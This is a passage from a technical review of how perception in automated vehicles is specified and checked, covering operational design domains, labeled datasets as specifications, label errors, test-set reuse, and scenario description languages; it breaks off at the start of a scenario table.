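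*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the safety case in two. The developer argues that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it, including during unplanned excursions. Recognizing the boundary is a separate assurance task, so good results on detecting pedestrians in daylight would not count as evidence that the shuttle can detect dusk.

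What the vehicle should do near a boundary is also partly unsettled. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews research in which monitoring triggers reduced operation before normal driving becomes unsafe, much as the shuttle slows when rain begins. It also cites work showing that safety after a fault depends on when and how the vehicle stops. A British paper from September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, lists unresolved questions about the UN rules, including when a feature should deactivate after the vehicle leaves its ODD and what the vehicle should record.

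### Assumptions that imply safety

People write an ODD from their knowledge of roads and weather, and nothing guarantees that a vehicle inside it is safe. Seshia and colleagues propose starting instead from a system S and a property Φ that it should satisfy. In their approach, called introspective environment modeling, an algorithm looks for assumptions A about the environment that guarantee S satisfies Φ. The system must also be able to check A efficiently while it runs.

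Ideally A would be the weakest such set of assumptions, since weaker assumptions allow the vehicle to drive in more situations. Seshia and colleagues accept that developers may need stronger ones, because A must be easy to monitor and, if there is a human operator, understandable enough for the system to explain why it may be unable to satisfy Φ.

Let Φ be the property that the shuttle never hits a stationary obstacle. The shuttle travels at 7 meters per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 meters per second squared. It covers 3.5 meters before braking and 7²/(2 × 3), or about 8.2 meters, while braking, for a total of 11.7 meters. To guarantee Φ, it is therefore sufficient to assume that perception reports every obstacle in the shuttle's path by the time the obstacle is 12 meters away.

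However, the shuttle can't monitor this assumption. If an obstacle first appears on its list at 8 meters, the shuttle detects the violation too late, and if perception never reports the obstacle, the shuttle can't detect the violation before impact. A gauge can check that rainfall is below 2.5 mm per hour, but that condition implies nothing about obstacles. For learned perception, the assumptions the proof would need tend to be about whether perception is correct, and checking them at run time requires a second source of truth.

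On its project page, BerkeleyLearnVerify, the Berkeley group behind the proposal asks for assumptions that are "monitorable by reliable sensors". A laser scanner that looks for anything solid within 12 meters, without classifying it, might qualify. The proof would then depend on the physics of the scanner rather than on a learned model of what a pedestrian looks like. The shuttle would also brake for harmless objects, and people would still have to establish that the scanner detects dark clothing in the rain.

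The results so far are modest. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues reported that extracting monitorable assumptions was feasible in simple cases and might be easiest during controller design, but needed more research to become practical. The group's project page also describes SOTER, a framework that pairs an unverified component with a fallback and a rule for switching between them. This reduces what engineers have to prove about the unverified component, but the switching rule still has to detect problems in time. The page's two industrial case studies, on a neural network that taxis aircraft and on testing autonomous vehicles, used the group's tools for generating scenes and analyzing systems. Neither demonstrated that a car can monitor a sufficient set of assumptions about its own perception in city traffic.

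### Why the attributes may not match the failures

People choose ODD attributes that they can name, measure and explain to a regulator or a city council, such as millimeters of rain per hour. A network receives only pixels, which rain affects through drops on the lens, reflections on the road and lower contrast. Light rain on a street full of lit shop windows may confuse the shuttle's detector, while heavier rain under an even gray sky may not. A limit of 2.5 mm per hour would then permit the dangerous case and forbid a harmless one.

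*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to vision-based aircraft landing, makes the general point that system-level ODD boundaries don't always align with the data boundaries that matter to a learned component. Sometimes no attribute could mark the boundary. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a network classifies two video frames differently even though a human cannot tell them apart, so any ODD that people could write would treat the frames alike.

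*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* also discusses defining the ODD by the ranges and distributions of the data. A monitor could then raise an alarm when an image looks unlike the training images, even if nobody has a name for the difference. This might catch the bear. But a city council could not read such an ODD, and the network can still get an image wrong when it closely resembles the training data. A team could reasonably keep both kinds of ODD, since they have different uses.

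Defenders of written ODDs can fairly reply that nobody expects the first version to be right. The ISO draft describes defining an ODD as a process that may be iterative, in which developers add or remove attributes and widen or narrow their values. According to Sidley's summary of the January draft of the UN rules, manufacturers must also use what they learn from the required monitoring to refine their list of hazards. If the shuttle brakes late on three leafy streets in one autumn, the team can add leaf cover to the ODD.

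The reply is strongest for failures like this one, which leave a trace and share a cause that people can name. If the detector misses a pedestrian who steps back onto the curb in time, there may be no trace, because the shuttle's log shows an empty street. Teams can recover some of these cases by looking for people who were first detected at 10 meters but should have been detected at 30, or by comparing camera and laser data. Other failures will have no common condition to exclude, so the team has to improve the detector or add another sensor. Even the leaf rule helps only if the shuttle can tell, while driving, how much of the lane the leaves cover.

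## Labeled data as the definition of correct perception

An operational design domain (ODD) leaves open what perception must report, and developers usually settle this by labeling images. Annotators draw a box around each pedestrian, car or cyclist and give the box a class. Engineers call these labels ground truth. They train the detector on one part of the labeled data and score it on another part, the held-out data. A detection counts as correct if it matches a label, so every labeling decision is also a decision about what the detector should do.

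### From the class list to the pass threshold

KITTI, a widely used driving dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, has separate classes for pedestrians, seated people and cyclists. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabeled KITTI's pedestrians. They asked annotators whether each figure was a real human and what the person was doing. They then multiplied the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "walking, running or standing", so a person lying in the road does not count as a pedestrian.

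Classes could instead be derived from what the car has to do. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) went through the German traffic code and grouped objects that require the same behavior from a driver. With some further distinctions for collision risk, they arrived at 49 categories. nuScenes, the driving dataset with the most detection classes, has 23. The two counts are not fully comparable because many of the legal categories are places, such as motorways, which would not be labeled with bounding boxes. Still, the law requires a car to yield to some road users but not to wild animals, and a planner cannot obey the law if the class list merges objects that the law treats differently.

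The annotation guide sets how small or hidden an object can be before annotators leave it out. KITTI's guidelines set a minimum height of 25 pixels, and the dataset marks some regions "don't care" because they contain unlabeled objects. *Towards Scenario- and Capability-Driven Dataset Development and Evaluation* (Grün, Nolte and Maurer, 2024) reports that lane datasets differ even more. Caltech Lanes annotators labeled painted lines but not curbs, so a detector trained on those labels would not find the edge of a road that has only a curb. TuSimple annotators continued lane lines behind other vehicles, and some of these lines are clearly guesses.

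The sampling plan determines where and when the cameras record. All 1,225 images in Caltech Lanes come from two roads in Pasadena on one clear day around noon, so a perfect score on them does not show how well a lane detector works in rain.

To score a detector, engineers need a rule for when a predicted box matches a labeled one. They usually compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, and count a match if it reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. Recall is the share of labeled objects that the detector finds, the miss rate is the share it misses, and precision is the share of its detections that match a label. Detectors attach a confidence to each box, and accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of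 precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes, and someone then chooses the value that counts as a pass.

### One detector, two miss rates

Suppose a test set shows 200 people, some of them partly hidden behind parked cars. The figures are made up.

| Visible part of the person | People | Found by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 120 | 117 |
| 50% to 80% | 40 | 34 |
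| 20% to 50% | 40 | 16 |

If the guide requires a label for everyone who is at least half visible, there are 160 labels. The detector finds 151 of these people and misses 9, a miss rate of 5.6%. If the guide requires a label for everyone who is at least one-fifth visible, there are 200 labels, and the detector misses 33 people, or 16.5%. With a maximum allowed miss rate of 7%, the same detector passes under the first guide and fails under the second.

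The stricter visibility limit also leaves 16 people who were less than half visible without labels, even though the detector correctly found them. These detections count as false alarms unless the scoring software ignores the regions those people occupy. Engineers who retrain the detector to reduce its false alarms will make it less likely to report people who are about to step out from between parked cars.

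In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled every visible object of seven classes in KITTI, including those in the "don't care" regions, and ended up with 60% more objects. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original labels, had an average precision (AP) of 74.7 on those labels and 26.7 on the new ones. Its average recall fell from 78.3 to 35.4. The AP of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. YOLOv8-L had probably learned KITTI's labeling rules along with the appearance of cars and pedestrians, and leaving those objects out was correct under the original specification.

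### Deriving requirements for a dataset

Safety engineers try to make such decisions deliberately. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building the safety case of a learned component. Developers first turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the component, then derive data requirements from those. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a detector for stop signs and other traffic signs on British roads. The data requirements fall under four headings.

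Relevance means that the images resemble what the car will see. The example uses images from Germany, so the developers remove signs that don't exist in Britain. Removing them doesn't account for Germans driving on the right, which puts most signs on the other side of the road.

For the labels to be accurate, each box must contain the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. Reviewers check a random sample of boxes.

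A balanced dataset has the same number of images of every sign. Warnings about particular kinds of wildlife are too rare for this, so the developers merge them into one class. The shortage of images has changed the class list, and mistaking one animal for another on these signs no longer counts as a detector error.

Completeness requires images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The example distinguishes four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes of sign would take 74,304 images, and the dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations can't occur, but one image of each would be weak evidence anyway. The developers look at how rain, fog and glare are distributed, find too little heavy rain, and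 add synthetic images.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a life cycle for their datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes its stages. Developers derive requirements from the component's safety requirements and the ODD, design the dataset, then collect and label the images. They verify that the dataset meets its requirements, validate that it serves its purpose, and maintain it as conditions change. A dataset with the required number of night images, all from well-lit streets, would pass verification, so developers would have to catch the problem during validation. Throughout the first three stages, developers also analyze how shortcomings in the data could cause harm, and add requirements in response. They must protect properties such as independence, which they violate if they put neighboring frames of one video into both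 the training and the test set.

Showing that a dataset matches an ODD requires a link between the two. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes describing the ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's possible motion, the motion of others nearby, and the surroundings. A support function then assigns to each scenario the images that show it. A dataset is complete if its images cover the scenarios, and it has sufficient support if each scenario has a minimum number of images. A third property is whether the distribution of images represents the ODD without bias. Developers can also trace images back to scenarios and discard any image that belongs to none. Rabe has not yet tested the method on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes.

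Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, add a condition on performance. For each combination of ODD attributes o, such as rain at dusk with a pedestrian 40 meters away, the detector's score s must reach a target τ with high probability:

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted chance of falling short. If the condition fails, either the detector performs poorly in these circumstances or there are too few images to tell, and the two cases need different remedies.

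Both proposals depend on the quality of the ODD's attributes, and neither covers the labels. A developer can trace 500 images to "pedestrian, rain, dusk" without having decided whether a half-hidden pedestrian should get a bounding box.

### A complete safety case for an emergency brake

Carmakers rarely publish safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, therefore built a small system and released everything. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on rural roads and exists only in a simulator. Its radar detects objects ahead, and a YOLO network uses the camera image to classify them as pedestrians or not. The team followed AMLAS, which prescribes 34 artifacts, and published 185 gigabytes of annotated data. Engineers from the participating organizations inspected the data specification line by line before the team finalized it.

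The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it might brake for nothing, which the driver can't counteract. When the radar estimates that a collision is less than four seconds away, the network must meet these requirements, among others:

- It identifies pedestrians within 80 meters with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 meters.
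- In 99% of sequences of five frames, it misses no pedestrian within 80 meters in more than one frame.
- It places pedestrians within 50 centimeters of their actual position.

These requirements are precise enough to test, but small differences in wording matter a great deal. A network that missed a pedestrian in a random 7% of frames would miss at least two frames in about 4% of five-frame (half-second) sequences, four times what the sequence requirement allows. To comply, it could miss no more than about 3% of frames. Real misses tend to come in runs because successive frames look alike, which makes the sequence requirement even harder to meet.

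The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then validated it empirically for SMIRK. Another requirement is that the network reject false positives that do "not resemble the training data", which makes the dataset part of the written specification. To meet it, the team added a "safety cage", a second mechanism that checks for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

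Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's very limited ODD, and warn against ever using the system in a real vehicle. One of their main lessons is that synthetic images are a particularly weak source of negative examples, because a detector in simulation can only mistake an object for a person if somebody put that object in the simulation. They also found that engineers needed training to understand how object detection is scored. Finally, the whole team has to agree on the formula for choosing among trained networks, because it sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed pedestrian.

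### Annotation as a contract

In industry, the people who write the annotation guide often work for a different company from those who apply it. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports what 19 practitioners said about data and annotation in Habibullah and colleagues' interviews, and adds a workshop with 25 people from the industry.

One engineer worried less about boxes that were two pixels off than about objects labeled as one class in one image and another in the next, because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently". At the workshop, consistency received the most votes of any annotation problem, and pixel precision received none. The ranking means little, though, since consistency got about five of 31 votes and the runners-up about four each.

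Interviewees said that annotators may not know whether to commit to a label or mark an object as unclear, and that a time limit, such as 20 seconds per image, makes careful judgment harder. Carmakers ask suppliers for measures of annotation quality, but suppliers struggle to define any. One participant's customers demanded that the system "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", which the participant had to break down into something feasible. Some carmakers now look for partners who can revise the specification with them as they go, instead of sending it to five vendors and picking the cheapest.

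### How often labels are wrong

Penquitt and colleagues measured label errors in two street datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. At least 11 annotators judged the class of each object. The table gives the number of unlabeled objects as a percentage of the original labels.

| Dataset | Any size, agreement of at least 50% | At least 40 pixels tall, agreement of at least 80% |
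|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% |

Wrong classes were much rarer than missing boxes. For KITTI's pedestrians alone, the 2025 study put the share of missing or badly placed labels at between 18% and 49%, depending on the rules for size, certainty and "don't care" regions. Its counts for pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall give about 13%, which is below that range.

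KITTI's error rate depends mostly on which objects its annotators should have labeled. Some missing labels are slips, where an annotator overlooked a person the annotation guide covered, and others are for people the guide excluded. Engineers who find a wrong test case in ordinary software can correct it by consulting the requirement. Annotators can correct slips by consulting the guide in the same way, but if the guide doesn't cover a case or is unsuitable, there is nothing more authoritative to consult. A label error is an error in the specification because a missing label makes the correct output count as wrong, in both training and testing, until somebody notices.

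A few random labeling errors often matter little in a large dataset, and Penquitt and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors stayed mostly the same after relabeling. But the objects missing from the labels are disproportionately small, hidden or crowded together, so more data labeled in the same way would have the same gaps.

Correcting labels is also slow. The most careful procedure in the 2025 study took about 125 seconds of annotators' time to validate each box. The quickest, in which annotators only answered "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred new errors. Software that searches for label errors missed up to 66% of them.

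### Detectors that score the same

Even perfect labels would define the right answer only for the images in the dataset. Suppose nearly every pedestrian in a dataset is on a marked crossing. One detector might learn to recognize bodies, and another might rely partly on the stripes. They could score the same on held-out images but give different results for someone who crosses elsewhere.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Accuracy was nearly identical on ordinary held-out images but varied much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones. The data and the training procedure did not determine which of the classifiers the developers would get.

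Later results on driving data support the same conclusion. On Cityscapes' original labels, the detectors RT-DETR-L and YOLOv8-L have APs of 38.2 and 38.1. On the labels that Penquitt and colleagues collected, they are almost two points apart, at 42.5 and 44.4. The images are the same, so this modest difference comes from the labels. The change is drastic on KITTI, where Grounding DINO goes from far behind both detectors to well ahead of them. Abbaspour and colleagues also describe research on systems that map the road from camera images. When the researchers tested these systems in places absent from the training data, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs work best no longer held.

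Developers can respond by testing for more properties. In Hawkins's example, they train many different networks, keep those that pass, choose the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms, then measure how much artificial haze it tolerates. The haze test rules out some networks that would have passed on the original score alone, but networks that pass it can still differ in other ways.

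### What average precision leaves out

Suppose a test set has 1,000 labeled pedestrians, 20 of them within 15 meters of the car. One detector misses 100 distant pedestrians. Another misses 80 distant pedestrians and all 20 of the near ones. Both have a recall of 90%, and if their confidence scores and false alarms are alike, they also have the same average precision (AP), because both metrics give every labeled pedestrian the same weight regardless of distance.

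It also treats all confusions between classes alike. Mori and colleagues point out that mistaking a tree for a pole may not matter, while mistaking a person for a pole can be critical. Mistaking a child for a dog may also be worse than the reverse. A composite score makes such differences harder to see. In the stop sign example, an mAP of 0.90 represents three safety requirements, on missed signs, false detections and position, so developers have to show separately that no detector can reach that score by doing well on two and badly on the third.

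Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, propose tying the metric to braking distance. They calculate that a car decelerating at 7 meters per second squared on a dry road, with no reaction time, needs 14 meters to stop from 50 km/h, 55 meters from 100 km/h and 93 meters from 130 km/h. They compute AP separately for the objects beyond each of these distances and average the results into an "automotive mAP". With this metric, good results close to the car no longer mask a detector's failure to detect objects beyond 60 meters.

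The subsets are nested, so a pedestrian at 100 meters counts in all three and one at 10 meters counts in none. This suits a test of whether a car sees far enough ahead to stop, but it leaves out a child who runs out from behind a van. The distances are also too short, because half a second of reaction time at 130 km/h adds another 18 meters. An average of three scores can also hide a bad one. Setting a separate limit for each distance, as SMIRK does at 50 and 80 meters, avoids this.

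No metric can make up for missing labels, however. Diviš and colleagues looked for pedestrians beyond the highway braking distance in the front-camera images of six large driving datasets. They found 55 in Lyft Level 5, six in nuScenes, and none in KITTI, Waymo, A2D2 or ONCE. Testing a pedestrian detector on any of those four therefore cannot measure how well it detects pedestrians at that distance.

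## Circularity when the same data defines and checks perception

A dataset without distant pedestrians is a problem for training as well as testing, because a detector trained on it never learns to find people at that distance.

When a single collection process supplies the training images, the test images and the labeling rules, a detector's test score estimates how often its output agrees with that process. Anything the process leaves out is missing from both the requirement and the check, so the score would be the same whether or not the detector could handle it.

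Ordinary software can have a cruder version of this problem. Suppose a programmer writes a function that calculates parking fees and forgets that parking is free on Sundays. To test it, the programmer runs it on 500 cases and saves the outputs as the expected answers. The function then passes all 500 tests, including those for Sundays. Such tests can detect later changes in the function's output, but not the original mistake.

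Held-out labels are better than this, because people usually draw them without seeing the detector's output, and detectors often fail to match them. The situation is more like a programmer and a separate tester both working from a fee schedule that omits the Sunday rule. The tester can find mistakes in the code but not the omission. How serious the circularity is depends on what the training and test data share, which may be places, labeling rules, a history of tuning, or the model that produced the labels.

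### A shared sampling gap

Research on systems that map the road from camera images provides some of the clearest measurements of this circularity. Developers often train these systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, which separate training from test data by time. This split works for detecting cars, because they move, but not for mapping lanes and curbs, which stay in place. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that 85.5% of nuScenes test samples and 41.9% of Argoverse 2 test samples lie within 5 meters of a training sample. A model can therefore score well by recognizing a building and reproducing the map it learned for that location. When the researchers retrained and tested existing methods on geographically separate data, some lost more than 45 points of mean average precision.

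Even a geographical split usually stays within the cities where the data was recorded. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, 2020) trained lidar-based car detectors on each of five driving datasets and tested them on the other four. A detector trained on KITTI had an AP of 82.5 on KITTI for cars that were close and in full view. Its AP for such cars fell to 11.9 on Waymo's American data, where a detector trained on Waymo's data reached 85.3.

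The main cause was the size of the cars. Germany's best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 meters long, and America's was a Ford pickup of about 5 meters. Wang and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and labeled boxes overlapped by more than 70%. A 4-meter box covers at most 80% of the pickup's length, and if it is also 10% too small in both width and height, the overlap falls to 65%, so the detector can find the pickup and still fail the test. A simple correction for average car size recovered 41.4 points of AP. A test on KITTI could not have exposed the problem, because its training and test images both show German traffic.

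### A shared labeling convention

New images don't help if annotators label them by the same questionable rules. When Penquitt and colleagues relabeled KITTI, the APs of YOLOv8-L and two other detectors trained on the original labels fell from between 65.3 and 78.5 to between 26.7 and 27.3. All three had learned from the same labels, so their good scores on those labels didn't independently confirm each other, though an engineer might have thought they did because the detectors' designs differ considerably.

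This comparison exaggerates the problem, because many of the added objects lie in KITTI's "don't care" regions. In the larger part of the dataset, excluding those regions reduces the number of missing boxes from 17,371 to 4,933. Some classes still changed a great deal. The original labels include 222 seated people, and the new ones include 1,030.

### Repeated tuning against one test set

Even a well-chosen test set loses value when a team uses it repeatedly. Suppose a detector passes if it misses at most 7% of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set. A detector with a true miss rate of 8% has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If a team tries 20 such detectors and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. Real versions of a detector make many of the same errors, which lowers this figure.

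Statisticians can correct for 20 attempts if the team lists them in advance. The correction fails if the team uses each result to decide what to try next, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They trained on half the examples and held out the rest. They then kept the numbers whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, and combined the 500 most strongly correlated into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half.

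This also happens outside simulations. In contests run by Kaggle, participants submit many entries against one test set, and the organizers score the final entries on a second, unused set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that comparing scores on the two sets frequently reveals significant overfitting to the reused one.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, and their result was more surprising. Researchers had been comparing classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, for almost a decade. The team followed the original procedure to assemble a new test set of 10,000 images, and did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. On the new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and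 by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, which suggests that overfitting alone doesn't explain the drop. Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.7. If years of tuning had merely fitted classifiers to the old images, the newer classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old.

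Recht and colleagues divide the difference in error rates L between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts, where D and D′ are the populations of images behind the two sets:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Tuning affects L_S − L_D. Random sampling error accounts for L_D′ − L_S′, which is only about one point for a test set of this size. The researchers attribute most of the drop to L_D − L_D′, meaning the new images were slightly harder. To show how easily this can happen, they built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labeled. The sets differed only in the share of annotators who had to recognize the object, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points. The study doesn't rule out that tuning inflated every classifier's score by the same amount.

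*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then explained most of the remaining drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues had matched new photographs to old ones by the share of annotators who accepted the label, using about ten annotators per image. With so few annotators, some difficult photographs look easy by chance, and the pool of new candidates probably contained a higher proportion of difficult photographs. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each image and corrected for this bias. After the correction, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

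There is good evidence that selection rules strongly affect scores, but little evidence that tuning distorted the ImageNet ranking. This is limited reassurance for carmakers, because the groups of images that matter most for safety can be tiny. Lyft Level 5 has only 55 pedestrians beyond highway braking distance, and a team could overfit to them much more easily than to 10,000 photographs.

### Labels from larger models

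Carmakers record far more driving than people can label, so they increasingly use models to label it. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe such a system at Waymo in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*. A large detector finds objects in each lidar frame, a tracker links them over time, and further networks refine each object's box using all the frames in which it appears. Because the system works on recordings, it can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If a parked van hides half a car, a later frame may show the rest. On the segments chosen for a comparison with human annotators, the system's labels were as good as theirs or slightly better.

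Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) report that in-car detectors trained on labels from *DetZero*, a later system of the same type, did as well as detectors trained on human labels, or slightly better.

These are strong results, and a labeler with hindsight can correct many mistakes that a detector in the car would make. But in both systems, refinement starts from objects the initial detector found. If that detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, there is no track to refine and no label. A smaller detector trained on these labels learns to miss such pedestrians. If the test labels come from the same system, the omission counts as correct, much as a program passes a test whose expected answers were saved from its own output.

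Models also edit human labels. In *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025), a trained "teacher" detector adds missing labels and removes false ones before a "student" learns from them. The method treats the teacher's detections as reliable if they stay the same across altered versions of an image. This is a sensible way to filter out random errors, but it would not catch a teacher that consistently mistakes shop-window mannequins for people.

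The teacher may instead be a model trained on data other than the carmaker's own. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) uses OWLv2, a general model that finds objects from text descriptions, to label driving images for two small detectors. During training, each detector selects the labels that the other learns from. This can filter out wrong labels, but it can't add labels for objects that OWLv2 missed.

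Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic, all adapted from one foundation model. The large versions of the Critic analyze driving behavior and automatically build evaluation datasets. The common origin makes shared blind spots more likely, but confirming them would require measuring how often the Driver and the Critic miss the same pedestrian.

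### The data flywheel

Developers usually respond to gaps in a dataset by continuing to add to it. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which a company finds wrong predictions or labels in data from vehicles on the road, sends the recordings to annotators, retrains the model and deploys it again. By early 2026, Tesla's version had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving.

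A data flywheel works well against sampling gaps. If cars often brake late for people with strollers, engineers can collect hundreds of such scenes and retrain the detector, even if nobody thought of strollers when planning the dataset. The new images also come from the streets where the cars drive.

However, something has to reveal the failure first, such as a collision, a human driver taking over, a second sensor or another model. Suppose a fleet has two types of failure, each occurring 100 times a month. Monitoring catches half of the first type, because the car brakes hard, but only 1% of the second, because the car drives past people it never detected. The company receives 51 reports a month. If it fixes the first type completely, reports fall by 98%, from 51 to 1, but actual failures fall only by half.

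Marko and colleagues treat finding missing functionality during operation as a separate challenge. Vehicles need monitoring components that report reliably on their own safety, and engineers must then find the relevant recordings among an enormous number. If the monitor learned from the same labels as the detector, it may miss the same failures.

In Waymo's loop, the Critic flags poor driving, the company generates better behavior as training data, and the same Critic then verifies the fix in the Simulator. A simulator learned from fleet logs can share the gaps in those logs. Waymo adds a separate layer in the car that checks each planned path, but if that layer relies on the same list of objects used to plan the path, it can't catch a pedestrian missing from the list.

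Waymo also has evidence from outside the loop. In the same document, it reports well over 100 million driverless miles and less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. Serious crashes come to light regardless of the Critic's output. The crash record is good evidence about the car as a whole but much less informative about perception, because most missed objects never lead to a crash.

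### What a held-out test guarantees

The charge of circularity can be overstated. A detector that had merely memorized its training images would do badly on held-out ones. If engineers test a finished detector once, on 10,000 images drawn independently from one population, its score will be within about one percentage point of its true accuracy on that population, with 95% confidence. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the detector works.

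A statistical guarantee from a test set covers agreement with the labels on images from the same source. It holds only if the test images are independent of one another and of the detector. Ten thousand frames from a car waiting at traffic lights are equivalent to far fewer than 10,000 independent images, and a detector that the team has adjusted after each of 50 tests is no longer independent of the test set.

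### The price of independence

The cheapest improvement is to divide existing data by place. This requires no new driving, but someone has to balance the parts for weather, time of day and type of neighborhood. Dividing nuScenes this way reduced the overlap between its training and test samples to about 1%. Recording in new cities costs more but removes more of the sampling gap. ISO/PAS 8800 requires independence, and Abbaspour and colleagues list taking data only from the same streets, weather and traffic as a common violation. Dividing data by place and recording in new cities both leave the labeling rules unchanged.

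To limit tuning, a company can lock away a test set and replace it after a few uses, which means paying for new labels each time. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, makes one set last longer by comparing a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, engineers learn only that. Otherwise they get the held-out result with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the overfitting. Engineers can't look at the individual failures, though, so they need another dataset for diagnosis.

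Other teams' datasets are often free, but they differ in places, labels and tuning history all at once, so a bad score is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues had to convert four datasets to KITTI's format, and the lidar scanners also differed. They still traced most of the drop in accuracy to car sizes, which suggests that the effort can be worthwhile.

Independent annotators can expose mistakes and unwritten habits in the labels, but they are expensive. Penquitt and colleagues collected 22 or more judgments for about half the boxes in KITTI. Annotators' judgments can also depend on what they see beforehand. For Cityscapes' training images, annotators saw the existing labels and could only add to them, and the number of labeled cars rose by 5%. For the validation images, they started from scratch, and the number fell by 12.7% because they were too unsure about some of the objects originally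 labeled as cars. In COCO's kitchen images, suggesting a class raised the share of annotators who chose it by about 17 percentage points, but there was no such effect in KITTI. People who approve a model's labels may therefore be less independent than they appear, depending on how ambiguous the objects are.

Another sensor can remove errors that come from a particular viewpoint. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) combines drone images with lidar data from the ground to label the full extent of objects, including parts hidden from the road. Detectors trained on these labels were competitive with those trained on the dataset's own ground truth when the boxes only had to match loosely. The method requires a drone flight for each recording, and someone must align the two. Human vision can also serve as an outside standard if researchers measure what people can still recognize in a degraded image.

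More annotators or better sensors will not correct the class list. A drone can help establish that a person is lying in the road, but not whether the dataset should count that person as a pedestrian.

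## Scenario description languages as partial formal specifications

A labeled dataset contains only the situations that cameras happened to record. Engineers can also describe the traffic situations they want a car to handle, in languages precise enough for software to generate examples and check whether a given drive matches the description. These scenario programs look a lot like the specifications that formal verification needs, because their languages have a grammar and some mathematically define what each statement means.

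### One cut-in at three levels

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail for different stages of development. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, so that safety experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, optionally with a probability distribution or with conditions that link the parameters. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value.

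In a cut-in, one vehicle moves into the gap in front of another. A functional scenario might read: "The automated car drives in the left lane of a straight, two-lane motorway. A slower van ahead in the right lane moves into the car's lane." The table gives a logical version, with made-up ranges, and one of the infinitely many concrete scenarios it contains.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
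|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80 to 130 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Speed of the van | 70 to 110 km/h | 90 km/h |
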